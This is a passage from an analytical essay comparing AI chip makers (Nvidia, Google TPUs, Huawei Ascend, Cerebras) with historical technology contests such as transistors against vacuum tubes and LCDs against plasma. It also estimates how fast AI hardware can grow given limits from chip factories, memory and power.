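A start-up that spends the same amount on design and sells 20,000 chips has to recover $25,000 on each. It also has to persuade customers to adapt software written for CUDA. Google controls the software that runs on its TPUs and knows which models it will need to run in two or three years, so it can design the chip, the software and the models together. If the first version disappoints, Google can still find a use for it in its own data centres.

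Start-ups also have few large customers to sell to. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. The first four design their own chips. Manufacturing is another obstacle, because TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI chips and, according to Quartz, any challenger joins the queue behind Nvidia. A DIGITIMES analyst attributes Google's lead over other cloud companies to orders large enough to reserve manufacturing capacity in advance.

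But guaranteed volume is not enough. Microsoft and Meta also buy AI chips in enormous numbers, yet they have made far fewer of their own than Google or Amazon. Google had a long head start and a workload that suited its first chip. A start-up can get volume from another company, as Cerebras has done through its deal with OpenAI. Mint reports that 150 companies are working on more than 200 AI chip designs, and most of them will need a customer like OpenAI.

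### Huawei's linked systems

American export controls prevent Huawei from using TSMC, so its Ascend chips are slower than Nvidia's best. Huawei compensates by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, connects 384 chips with optical cables so that they can work on one model. The table compares it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which links 72 GPUs. The speed and power figures are April 2025 estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis, and the prices come from press and analyst reports.

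| | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| Peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic (quadrillion operations a second) | 300 | 180 |
| Power (kilowatts) | 559 | 145 |
| Price | about $8 million | about $3 million |

Each Huawei chip is less than a third as fast as an Nvidia chip. Huawei uses 5.3 times as many chips to get 1.7 times the total speed, but they draw 3.9 times the power, which is about 2.3 times as much electricity for the same amount of computing.

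That wasted power adds little to the system's cost. Nvidia systems of the same total speed would draw about 240 kilowatts, so the Huawei system needs an extra 320. At eight cents a kilowatt-hour, the extra power costs about $220,000 a year, less than 3 percent of the purchase price. The additional chips and the time they spend exchanging data are more serious drawbacks. Peak figures leave out that time, so the real gap could be larger, and it will vary from one model to another.

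Huawei has since improved the chip. 莊, in *《經濟學人》輝達中國市占跌至8%！華為AI晶片奪半壁江山、出口管制改寫市場*, lists a peak of one quadrillion 8-bit operations a second for the new Ascend 950PR and almost four quadrillion for Nvidia's H100. But the H100 figure assumes a mode that skips half the weights. Without that mode, the H100's peak is about two quadrillion, so the Ascend chip is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022. Huawei plans to link 8,192 chips of the same generation as the 950PR in a system called the Atlas 950, scheduled for the end of 2026.

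Estimates of Huawei's output vary widely. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* gives 812,000 chips for 2025. The research firm IDC counts 572,000 Huawei chips and 678,000 Nvidia chips in China for the first half of 2026, according to The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. But the investment firm Bernstein estimates that Huawei has about half of the Chinese market by sales and Nvidia has 8 percent. Bernstein counts only Nvidia chips that entered China legally, and it is not clear which ones IDC counts.

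On any of these figures, Huawei has an advantage in numbers only within a single system. Nvidia shipped about 22 times as much computing power as Huawei worldwide in the last quarter of 2025. Huawei is behind its rival in both numbers and quality, unlike the makers of the Sherman tank, who were behind only in quality.

Its success in China is also a poor test of what buyers prefer, because they cannot legally buy Nvidia's best GPUs and their government encourages them to buy Chinese ones. Smuggled servers with Nvidia's B300 chips reportedly sell there for about $1 million each, well above the normal price, which suggests that many customers would switch back if they could. Huawei has shown that a company can build a powerful AI system from inferior chips if its customers have plenty of electricity and little choice.

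### How much the GPU has changed

The GPUs that Nvidia sells to AI companies differ greatly from the gaming cards that trained AlexNet. The P100, released in 2016, had stacks of memory beside the processor, which let it read data much faster, and fast direct links between GPUs. A year later the V100 introduced matrix units, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers in one step, much as the TPU's grid does on a larger scale. Later generations added arithmetic on eight-bit or four-bit numbers, which is less precise, but halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed.

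Epoch AI calculates that the H100, released in 2022, cost six times as much as the P100 but did 17 times as much computing per dollar. One H100 therefore does about 100 times the work of a P100, a gain per chip that making more P100s could not have achieved.

Both volume and design contributed to some recent growth in AI computing power. Broadcom's TPU shipments rose by 65 percent in one quarter, and the total computing power of those shipments doubled. On a logarithmic scale, 72 percent of that growth came from more chips and 28 percent from faster ones. Across all AI chips, peak computing power grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while Epoch AI's estimate of inference capacity grew 4.6-fold. The difference comes from features such as memory and links, which peak computing power does not measure.

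The division between scale and new design is partly artificial, because sales pay for new designs. Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew from $15 billion in the year to January 2023 to $115 billion in the year to January 2025, when it spent about $13 billion on research. Nvidia entered the AI market with money and software from its gaming business, and AI sales now pay for chips that gamers would never have needed. It replaced most of the underlying hardware but kept CUDA so that customers' programs would still run, as Intel had done with x86.

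Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs are both now AI chips made in the hundreds of thousands each quarter, so the contest is not between an old design made in volume and a new one made in small numbers. Nvidia's strongest remaining advantages are its software and its ability to sell to everyone. Not having to pay Nvidia's margin is Google's strongest advantage.

### If the best methods need other hardware

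Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, warns that companies are spending tens of billions of dollars on data centres that suit only one way of training. A GPU centre works well when thousands of chips can each process a different part of the data and then combine their results. He expects this method to stop being worthwhile at around a million GPUs, because the chips would spend too much time communicating.

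He considers two ways training could change. If it came to depend on search, with models trying many answers and learning from the best, the work would divide easily between chips. Companies might have overpaid by perhaps 20 percent to put all their GPUs in one place, but they could still use them. The greater danger is a method whose steps have to happen one after another, such as a new kind of recurrent network. Training one copy of the model might then use only a hundred GPUs, and the rest of the data centre could not speed it up.

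The best chip for such a method would be the one that finished each step fastest, and Gwern thinks Cerebras comes closest. If, as he assumes, its chip took one millisecond per step and a GPU took 50, a model that took six months to train on Cerebras chips would take 25 years on GPUs. He cites an example from the company in which each step of a scientific calculation took 28 microseconds on a Cerebras chip and about 2,000 on a cluster of CPUs. That is a factor of about 71, though he gives it as more than 200, and the comparison is with CPUs, not GPUs.

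Gwern personally estimates the chance of such a shift at less than 25 percent. He recommends that a company spending $100 billion on GPUs also spend at least $100 million on insurance, for example by buying options on future Cerebras chips.

The losses might also be smaller than his example suggests. A model that trains one step at a time can still serve millions of users in parallel, so GPUs could run it for customers even if they could not train it. Companies also replace their chips often. Epoch AI found that for leading AI chips, the median time from release to the last frontier model trained on them was 3.9 years. If the training method changed suddenly, GPU owners could lose a few years of training use from their chips, but they would have had to replace most of them soon anyway.

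## When a new design won, and what separates the two kinds of case

People cite the steam hammer, the Model T and the other contests described so far as victories for scale because the mass-produced design won, or seemed to. A list chosen by outcome cannot show how often scale wins. Suppose 100 mass-produced designs each faced a better challenger and only 30 survived. Any six cases picked from the survivors would all be wins for scale, and the same would be true if 90 had survived. Even if all six had huge factories, that might not explain why they won, because the designs that lost might have had them too.

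Vacuum tubes and cathode-ray screens both lost to new designs, although their makers produced them by the hundred million.

### Transistors against vacuum tubes

A vacuum tube can amplify a radio signal. A heated cathode inside an airless glass bulb gives off electrons, and a small voltage on a wire grid controls how many reach a metal plate. A transistor does the same job inside a crystal of germanium or silicon, with no heater. John Bardeen and Walter Brattain demonstrated the first transistor at Bell Labs on 23 December 1947, according to History of Computer Communications.

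The table compares American sales of tubes and transistors. The tube figures up to 1962 come from The Radio Annual (1964), and the 1966 and 1970 figures for both come from the United States Tariff Commission's *Electronic Receiving Tubes and Transistors* (1971). The earlier transistor figures come from Dukat (1956), in *The Transistor in Industry*, Weekly Television Digest (1960) and Electronics World's *$15.1-Billion Electronics Market in 1963* (1963).

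| Year | Tubes (millions) | Average tube price | Transistors (millions) | Average transistor price | Transistors' share of combined value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 385 | $0.72 | 1.3 | $3.89 | 2% |
| 1955 | 480 | $0.75 | 3.6 | $3.36 | 3% |
| 1959 | 433 | $0.85 | 82 | $2.70 | 38% |
| 1962 | 361 | $0.83 | – | – | 49% |
| 1966 | 361 | $1.23 | 706 | $0.66 | 51% |
| 1970 | 185 | $0.90 | 312 | $1.02 | 66% |

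In 1955 a transistor cost about 4.5 times as much as a tube, and tubes outsold transistors by about 130 to one. Buyers paid the difference only where small size and low power were worth it. Dukat, a product manager at the electronics company Raytheon, recalled that transistors replaced tubes in hearing aids in 1953, when transistors cost more than $8 each. Portable radios came next, beginning with the Regency TR-1 in 1954. It contained four transistors and sold about 150,000 units, so it needed about 600,000 transistors, equal to an eighth of all those sold in 1954 and 1955.

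Car radios were a harder market for the transistor, because a driver had no reason to pay for a smaller set. Manufacturers compromised with a hybrid that used tubes for most of the circuit and one transistor to drive the loudspeaker. The hybrid ran directly from the car battery, so it didn't need the unreliable device that earlier sets used to raise the voltage for their tubes.

Transistors took longer to reach televisions. A large picture tube needed a signal of more than 100 volts, but the transistors that were fast enough failed at around 10 volts. Dukat thought that television sets would use transistors once transistors could compete with tubes on cost. In 1960, Sony announced an all-transistor portable television with an eight-inch screen and a price of $194.

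The armed forces were early customers too. They needed equipment that worked over a wide range of temperatures, and Dukat thought silicon transistors mattered most for this equipment because they tolerated more heat than germanium ones. Hughes Aircraft began making semiconductors in 1954 for its own fire-control systems, which aim weapons. Time's *Transistor Transition* put the company's semiconductor sales at $15 million to $20 million a year in the late 1950s.

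Transistor prices also had more room to fall. A single silicon crystal just over an inch wide could yield more than 2,000 transistors. Machines could make many parts of a tube, but the Tariff Commission describes workers welding fine wires inside each one, and some of those steps could not be automated. Tube makers already had so much experience that another year of production added little to it, while transistor output grew about 23-fold in the four years after 1955. The average price of tubes rose between 1955 and 1966, though a changing mix of tubes may explain part of the increase.

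Even so, tubes declined slowly. In 1957, 40 percent of the tubes sold replaced worn-out ones in existing sets. Electronics World noted in 1963 that forecasters had written off the tube industry many times. Tube sales in 1962 were $295 million, still slightly more than the $289 million for transistors.

Some of the old tube makers succeeded with transistors. Time reported that RCA, General Electric and Sylvania dominated transistors for consumer products, while newer firms led in many of the high-quality devices. The biggest of the newer firms was Texas Instruments, which had previously made instruments for oil exploration.

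Dukat wrongly expected that silicon transistors would always cost more than germanium ones unless someone found a cheap way to purify silicon. Silicon replaced germanium in most uses during the 1960s, which shows how hard it is to predict what a little-used design will cost after years of production.

The separate transistor then lost ground to the integrated circuit, which puts many transistors on one chip. Electronics World (1965) put integrated circuit sales at $18 million in 1963 and $40 million in 1964. The American government subsidised their development for military and space equipment because some of those systems contained nearly 250,000 separate components.

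### Liquid-crystal screens against cathode-ray tubes

A cathode-ray tube fires electrons at the back of a glass screen, which glows where they hit. The beam needs room to spread out, so a wider screen needs a deeper tube. The tube is also empty of air, so the glass has to be thick enough to withstand the atmosphere, which presses on the front of a 40-inch screen with a force of about five tonnes. Around 2001, a 40-inch Sony tube television weighed about 300 pounds.

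A liquid-crystal display (LCD) holds a thin layer of liquid, rather than a vacuum, between two sheets of glass, with a lamp behind and a polarising filter on each side. A voltage turns the molecules in the liquid, which changes how much light gets through the second filter. A good colour screen needs a separate transistor for every red, green and blue dot. A laptop screen of 1,024 by 768 pixels therefore contains about 2.4 million transistors, and a few faulty ones can make it unsaleable.

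RCA announced the first working liquid-crystal displays in 1968. They were too slow and dim for television, but they used very little power. In 1973 Sharp put one in a pocket calculator that ran for about 100 hours on a single small battery, and Seiko used another in a digital watch. In 1988 Sharp demonstrated a 14-inch colour screen with a transistor for each dot. Laptop makers bought such screens throughout the 1990s because no cathode-ray tube would fit in a laptop.

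Desktop computers followed, and LCD monitors overtook cathode-ray ones in about 2004. Televisions took a little longer. Sharp's 20-inch LCD television of 2001 cost 220,000 yen, or nearly $1,900, when a cathode-ray set of that size cost around $200. LCD televisions first outsold cathode-ray ones worldwide in the last quarter of 2007 and took about half the market in 2008. By 2010 a 32-inch LCD set, with more than twice the screen area of the 2001 Sharp, sold for about $400, so the price per unit of area had fallen by about 90%.

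### How LCDs beat plasma

Buyers of large flat televisions could also choose plasma screens, in which electricity makes gas glow in hundreds of thousands of tiny cells. Philips sold a 42-inch plasma set in America in 1997 for about $15,000, years before anyone offered an LCD television that large. Plasma showed deeper blacks than LCD and handled fast movement better, and for several years it was cheaper at sizes above 40 inches.

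LCD makers caught up by using larger sheets of glass. They build several screens on one sheet and then cut them apart, and a machine that handles larger sheets costs less per screen it makes. Around 1990 the sheets measured about 0.3 by 0.4 metres. Sharp's Sakai factory, which opened in 2009, used sheets of 2.88 by 3.13 metres, which had 75 times the area and were each large enough for eighteen 40-inch screens.

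LCD companies could pay for such factories because they also sold screens for laptops and monitors. Plasma makers could not enter those markets easily because small plasma cells were dim and inefficient. In 2010, plasma's best year, manufacturers sold about 18 million plasma televisions and 190 million LCD ones. Panasonic stopped making plasma screens in 2013, and Samsung and LG stopped in 2014.

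LCD probably beat plasma because of its larger factories, but plasma's design also had weaknesses. It used more electricity, looked dim in bright rooms and was harder to adapt to higher resolutions. Some buyers would have chosen LCD even at the same price.

### The cases compared

The time to reach half the market is measured from the first working product. Entries marked "est." are estimates, because no consistent sales count exists.

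| Winner | Rival | Kind of scale | Years to half the market | What limited growth | What ended its lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam hammer | Tilt and helve hammers | Size | Unknown | Weak demand, costly foundries | Forging presses, for the largest pieces |
| Model T | Other petrol cars | Volume | 6 | What buyers could afford | Demand for more than basic transport |
| Liberty ship | Faster turbine ships | Volume | No open market | Gears, steel, new yards | The Victory ship and the end of the war |
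| Sherman tank | Heavier M26 tank | Volume | No open market | Factory conversion, shipping | Heavier tanks |
| Silicon solar panels | Thin film | Volume and plant size | Ahead throughout (est.) | Polysilicon, until 2008 | Still ahead |
| Microprocessors in supercomputers | Vector processors | Volume from other markets | 10 (est.) | Parallel software, slow memory | Graphics processors, in the fastest machines |
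| x86 processors in PCs | RISC and other designs | Volume | 8 (est.) | Number of PC buyers | Still ahead in PCs |
| Graphics processors for AI | CPUs, then purpose-built chips | Volume from games, then AI | 8 (est.) | Software, then chip factories | Still ahead |
| Transistors | Vacuum tubes | Little at first | 15, by value | Price, speed, voltage | Integrated circuits |
| LCD televisions | Cathode-ray tubes | Larger glass sheets | 40 | Defects, price of large screens | Still ahead |
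| LCD televisions over 40 inches | Plasma | Larger sheets, volume from monitors | 5 (est.) | Price of large screens | Still ahead |

How fast a technology appears to spread depends heavily on the starting date. Ford introduced the Model T as a finished product when petrol cars were already more than twenty years old, while the transistor started as a laboratory device. Counted from the hearing aids of 1953, transistors took about ten years to reach half the market by value. LCD televisions took seven, counted from Sharp's 20-inch set of 2001. New designs may therefore spread about as fast as mass-produced ones once they suit a large market, with most of the extra time spent reaching that point. But all of these designs succeeded, and a sample that included failures would look slower.

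### What might separate the cases

A new design with much better performance did not always win. McCalpin's ocean programs ran more than 100 times as fast on a vector supercomputer as on a workstation, but microprocessors still took most of that market. Transistors won even though the first ones were worse than tubes in several ways, including speed and noise. Success depended more on whether enough buyers would pay for what the new design did well. Supercomputer users could usually wait longer for an answer, but tubes were too big for people who wanted a hearing aid that fitted in a pocket.

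Both transistors and LCDs had early customers who paid well, and each market led to a larger one. Revenue from calculator screens paid for better screens, which then suited laptops. Graphics processors sold to gamers before AI researchers used them. By contrast, the gallium arsenide chips in the Cray-3 had a market of a few government laboratories and no obvious larger one to follow. Once the polysilicon shortage ended, few makers of thin-film solar panels besides First Solar still had protected customers. First Solar has kept its customers, but thin film is still a very small part of the market, so even a lasting niche doesn't guarantee wider success.

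Compatibility with existing factories seems to affect how quickly a new design spreads more than whether it wins. TOPCon solar cells overtook PERC quickly because manufacturers could convert their old production lines. Transistors and LCDs won even though they needed entirely new factories.

Compatibility with what buyers already had separates the two kinds of case better. A transistor radio received the same stations as a tube radio, and an LCD television showed the same programmes as a cathode-ray one, so customers could switch without changing anything else. By contrast, Intel's Itanium ran old programs slowly, and an electric car was little use to a farmer without electricity. Arm processors succeeded in phones, where programmers had to write new software anyway.

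A physical limit on the incumbent helps explain which customers left first. No improvement in manufacturing could make a cathode-ray tube thin enough for a laptop. A vacuum tube has to heat its cathode, which takes nearly two watts in a common type such as the 6AU6. A machine with a million of them would use almost two megawatts for heating alone, so a modern processor could never have been made from tubes. Crystalline silicon panels faced a temporary shortage of polysilicon in 2008, not a physical limit of this kind.

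Such a limit matters only if buyers want something beyond it. Ford could have kept making the Model T indefinitely, but General Motors offered a car that customers liked better. Incumbents were in the greatest danger when they could not do a job that buyers would pay a high price for, especially if the rival fitted into the buyers' existing arrangements. This pattern comes from eleven overlapping contests whose results were already known, so it is a hypothesis to test on other cases.

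### Can a worse design stay ahead?

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur showed how chance could determine which technology wins. He assumed that each new adopter makes a technology more useful, perhaps because its makers learn or more people can service it. In his model, half the buyers naturally prefer technology A, half prefer B, and they arrive in random order.

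Suppose that a buyer's natural preference is worth $20, and that each earlier adopter of a technology adds $1 to its value. A buyer who prefers B will choose A when

$$n_A - n_B > 20$$

where the two numbers count earlier adopters of A and B. At first everyone follows their own preference, so the difference goes up or down by one at random. Once either technology leads by 21, every later buyer chooses it. That happens after 441 buyers on average (21 squared), and each technology is equally likely to win.

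Arthur also gave an example in which the worse technology is certain to win. Technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains one point for every ten adoptions. Technology B is worth only 4 at first but gains three points for every ten. B would be better after 30 adoptions, but the first buyer chooses A, and so does everyone after. By the fiftieth adoption, A is worth 15, while B would have been worth 19 if buyers had adopted it instead.

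The model leaves out an owner of B who can afford to sell it at a loss until it catches up. It also treats all buyers as one market. The popularity of tube radios did not make a tube hearing aid more useful to its buyer, so the tube's huge lead gave it little protection in that market. A separate market can let a challenger gain the experience it needs before it competes for the incumbent's main customers.

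Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) gives the most famous supposed example of lock-in. Typewriter makers adopted the QWERTY layout in the 1870s, partly to keep the type bars from jamming. Typists learned it because most machines had it, and companies bought machines that typists could use. August Dvorak patented an alternative in 1936, and David cited US Navy experiments in which faster typing repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

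Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found that the Navy had compared groups of typists who started at different speeds, and that Dvorak himself had probably been involved in the study. In a 1956 government trial, typists who retrained on Dvorak's keyboard needed about 25 days to regain their old speed, and then improved no more than QWERTY typists given extra practice. In other studies, his layout appeared to be only a few percent faster, which might not justify the retraining.

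The 1956 trial has critics too, partly because its original data have not survived. But Liebowitz and Margolis were right that the survival of an old design does not prove lock-in unless the alternative was better by more than the cost of switching. Their evidence weakens the keyboard example but does not refute Arthur's model, which shows that lock-in can happen under its assumptions, not how often it does.

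Robin Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) offers a more substantial case, the light-water reactor. Most nuclear power stations use this design, in which ordinary water both cools the fuel and slows the neutrons. The US Navy developed it for submarines, where a compact reactor was valuable. When electricity companies began to order reactors, the government had already funded years of engineering work on light-water reactors. In the 1960s, General Electric and Westinghouse sold complete plants at fixed prices, taking a loss to build up the market.

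Cowan argued that gas-cooled or heavy-water reactors might have been better for power stations, but that light-water reactors were established before those designs were ready. Canada's heavy-water reactors ran well, which makes the claim plausible. But nobody can know what the rival designs would have cost after equal investment, and American light-water plants became more expensive to build in the 1970s even as builders gained experience. The case is better evidence that early military orders can decide which design is adopted than that the wrong design was chosen.

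### Does scaling up produce sudden jumps?

A technology that wins by scale might improve gradually, or leap ahead when somebody builds a much larger version. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, looked for leaps in 38 historical trends, including the height of buildings and the speed of chess programs.

The researchers measured a jump by how many years ahead of the trend it arrived. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by two a year. If it reaches 800 five years later, it has made 100 years' progress in five years, which is a jump of 95 years. Twenty of the trends contained at least one jump of more than ten years, and 15 contained one of more than a century. Ten events produced jumps of more than a century that also stood out clearly from the earlier trend.

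AI Impacts warns that its rates are at best a loose upper bound for technology in general, because it chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Grace (2020) also says in *Discontinuous progress in history* that much of the data is unreliable, but expects the broad results to hold.

Making things bigger does seem to produce jumps. Trends in the size of objects averaged more than five jumps each, compared with about two across all trends. Of the ten clearest events, four were mainly larger versions of existing things: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the George Washington Bridge and the Paris Gun, a German cannon of the First World War. The bridge also relied on a new theory of design. The other six were more novel, such as the transatlantic telegraph and nuclear weapons.

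The *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was about six times as large by volume as any other ship. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) calculates that it was roughly 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. Its owners never filled its cargo holds, and it lost money for years before a company bought it to lay telegraph cables. No one built a longer ship for more than forty years. The jump in size depended on the ambitions of its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, rather than demand.

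The size of that jump also depends on which curve is used. Warship growth had been accelerating, and a curve that allows for this puts the *Great Eastern* only 11 to 13 years ahead. But that curve reaches unlimited size by about 1869, so it could not have held for long.

Higher production volume is more likely to affect cost, and the study found no clear jumps in cost. Nuclear weapons released about 4,500 times as much energy as TNT for their weight, but were not clearly cheaper for the same explosive power. The price of books fell sharply after the printing press, though it had fallen by a similar amount not long before, probably when paper replaced parchment. Printing more clearly sped up the growth of book production, whose doubling time fell from 104 years to 43. These are only a few measures with poor data, but they suggest that mass production is more likely to speed up a trend than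 to cause a sudden jump.

Gradual progress can also look sudden when it crosses a threshold. Aeroplanes became faster and flew further for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could make the trip. When Alcock and Brown flew across the ocean without stopping in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Someone who had followed the range of aeroplanes could have anticipated the jump.

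Neither of the study's two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, contained a jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. The researchers judged AlexNet's winning result in 2012 to be only a few years ahead of the previous trend, though they had just two earlier years of results to compare it with.

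## How fast advanced AI hardware could spread

Both AI trends that AI Impacts examined ended well before the current boom in AI hardware. The boom raises three questions: how fast the total amount of hardware can grow, how fast a new chip can replace older ones, and how fast chips can reach more companies and countries. Since 2024 the total has grown very quickly, and each generation of chips has soon amounted to more than everything sold before it. But a few American companies own a larger share of the hardware than they did at the start of 2024.

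### How fast the total is growing

By the end of 2025, customers had bought AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That total had tripled during the year. Customers were probably running the equivalent of about 16 million H100s if chips take three months to go into service, or 12 million if they take six.

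In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the computing power sold each quarter rose about sixfold. Epoch AI estimates that it has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Designers shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. If shipments keep growing 2.5-fold a year, they will add about 33 million during 2026 and bring the total to about 53 million, 2.65 times the total a year earlier. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives almost the same growth, 2.6-fold, for its latest yearly comparison.

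Nvidia's sales are consistent with these estimates. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, 110 percent more than a year earlier. AI chips do about 30 percent more computing per dollar each year, so 2.1 times the spending should buy about 2.7 times the computing power. The comparison is rough because the revenue includes sales of networking equipment as well as chips.

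Money may slow this growth first. Spending on AI chips and data centres will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, or about 3 percent of American GDP, and the largest cloud companies have been raising theirs by about 70 percent a year. If all AI spending grew that fast, it would reach $4.9 trillion in 2029, about 15 percent of America's present GDP. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, raise money from investors or use their savings.

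Total AI computing power would keep growing for years even if spending stopped rising. If companies spent the same amount each year as in 2026 and chips improved by 30 percent a year, the total would grow about 1.8-fold in 2027, 1.6-fold in 2028 and 1.5-fold in 2029.

### Chip factories and packaging

Factory capacity also limits how many chips companies can buy. An AI chip combines a logic chip, which does the arithmetic, with stacks of fast memory in a special package. Epoch AI estimates that the logic chip leaves the production line about 16 weeks before the finished product ships, and that packaging happens about eight weeks before. Customers then need a few weeks to three months to install it. Even if every supplier had spare capacity, an order would take roughly five to seven months to become working hardware.

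A new chip factory takes years to reach volume production. TSMC began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. In Taiwan, where experienced builders and suppliers are nearby, TSMC needs closer to two years.

A factory for the most advanced chips also needs EUV machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. It sold 44 in 2024, and customers usually wait 12 to 18 months for delivery. A chipmaker can shorten the total wait by ordering the machines while it constructs the building, but ASML and its suppliers, such as the maker of its mirrors, also need time to expand.

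The supply of advanced logic chips has not limited AI much so far. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used only about 12 percent of the world's supply for their AI chips in 2025, while makers of phones, PCs and other products used most of the rest. AI companies can therefore get more logic chips by outbidding these buyers. In principle, AI chip output could grow about eightfold before it required a new factory.

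If their use of logic chips doubled every year, they would exhaust that reserve in about three years, roughly as long as the Arizona factory took. In practice they would run short sooner, because phone makers will not give up all their chips. Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin, also uses TSMC's 3-nanometre process, and in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI expects capacity for such processes to become a more serious limit over the next few years.

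Packaging was the main bottleneck from late 2024 to early 2025. AI companies already used almost all of it, so they could not get more by outbidding other industries. The shortage eased as TSMC's packaging capacity grew almost fivefold in two years, from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 37,000 at the end of 2024 and 70,000 at the end of 2025. This growth suggests that packaging is the easier stage to expand.

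### Memory

The next bottleneck was high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of fast memory beside the logic chip. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it in large quantities. A Micron executive said in December 2025 that he had not seen such a gap between demand and supply in his 25 years in the industry.

Demand for memory grows faster than the number of AI chips because each new chip needs more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200. The four designers spent $52 billion on components in 2025, up from $22 billion in 2024, and HBM accounted for about two-thirds of the increase. Epoch AI expects the shortage to continue through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and EUV machines.

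SK Hynix expects the memory shortage to last longer, through 2030. A new memory factory takes roughly two or three years to build, so the company must expect demand to outgrow the factories it and its rivals are starting now. That could happen if spending on AI keeps rising by 70 percent a year. But a memory maker also benefits when customers expect a long shortage, because they then sign long contracts at high prices.

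Nvidia has signed such contracts, but few of them reach as far as 2030. Its commitments to buy supplies rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, mainly because of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). It expects to pay $69 billion of this by January 2027, $203 billion over the following year, $92 billion the year after that, and only about $26 billion later.

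In early 2008, the solar industry's polysilicon shortage also seemed likely to last, but within about three years new plants and slower demand had cut the price by almost 90 percent. The memory shortage could end the same way if AI spending levels off just as the new factories open. The evidence for a shortage through 2027 is therefore much stronger than the evidence for one through 2030.

### Power and permits

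Some executives consider electricity the real limit. In November 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that the company had chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked finished buildings close to power. One company may have too few buildings even while the industry as a whole is short of memory chips.

Installation times suggest that power was not the main limit on the industry as a whole up to late 2026. If it had been, unused chips would have piled up and installation would have taken longer. The cloud company CoreWeave cut its installation time from about three months to a matter of weeks during 2025. Nvidia claims that its largest customers had Rubin systems working within about a month, half the time the previous generation took. Both companies had reasons to advertise their speed.

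Power is also cheap compared with chips. Suppose a chip costs $30,000 and draws 1,000 watts, or 2,000 including its share of the servers and cooling. At eight cents a kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs $1,400 a year, less than 5 percent of its price. The owner would rather pay three times as much for electricity than leave the chip idle. Data-centre companies can therefore afford power sources that are expensive but quick to install, such as small gas turbines.

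xAI did this in Memphis, where it installed 100,000 GPUs in about four months in 2024. It took over an empty factory and ran gas turbines beside it. Local campaigners objected that the company had no permit for them, and the county did not issue one, for 15 turbines, until July 2025. The project would have taken far longer if xAI had waited for the permit.

Connecting to the grid can take longer than building a chip factory. American power plants that opened in 2023 had typically applied to connect about five years earlier. Demand for power is also rising quickly. Epoch AI finds that the electricity used per dollar of AI chips has stayed roughly constant, because the chips' energy efficiency and performance per dollar have improved at about the same rate. If spending rises by 70 percent a year, the power needed for new equipment rises about as fast.

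AI data centres had a capacity of roughly 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about the peak demand of New York State. If capacity grew 70 percent a year, they would need about 250 gigawatts four years later, roughly half of America's average electricity use. Small gas turbines could not easily supply that much, so power is more likely to be the main limit around 2030 than it was in 2025.

### How quickly new chips replace old ones

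When the total grows this fast, most of the hardware in use is always new. Suppose installed computing power grows by a factor G in a year, while owners retire a fraction r of what they had at the start. The share that is less than a year old is then

$$1 - \frac{1-r}{G}$$

If the total amount of AI hardware triples in a year and nobody retires any, two-thirds of it is less than a year old. The table compares this with slower growth. Its last column assumes that every buyer switches to the new generation on the same day.

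| Growth in a year | Retired in a year | Share under a year old | Time for a new generation to make up half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 0% | 67% | 8 months |
| 2.6-fold (latest estimate) | 0% | 62% | 9 months |
| 2.6-fold | 10% | 65% | 8 months |
| 1.8-fold (2027, if spending stays flat) | 0% | 44% | 14 months |
| 1.1-fold | 10% | 18% | 41 months |

Retiring old chips hardly affects how quickly new ones spread while total computing power is growing fast. At 2.6-fold growth a year, owners could keep every chip they had ever bought and still have 85 percent of their computing power in chips less than two years old. If growth slowed to 10 percent a year, a new generation would take more than three years to make up half of the total, even if owners retired some old chips.

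Buyers move to a new chip generation gradually. The next table shows how Nvidia's H100 generation replaced its A100 generation, using unit sales from Epoch AI. The figures include the slower versions that Nvidia made for China.

| Quarter | A100 generation (thousands sold) | H100 generation (thousands sold) | H100 generation's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2022 | 215 | 6 | 3% |
| Q4 2022 | 141 | 32 | 19% |
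| Q1 2023 | 88 | 64 | 42% |
| Q2 2023 | 91 | 183 | 67% |
| Q3 2023 | 83 | 316 | 79% |
| Q4 2023 | 24 | 442 | 95% |

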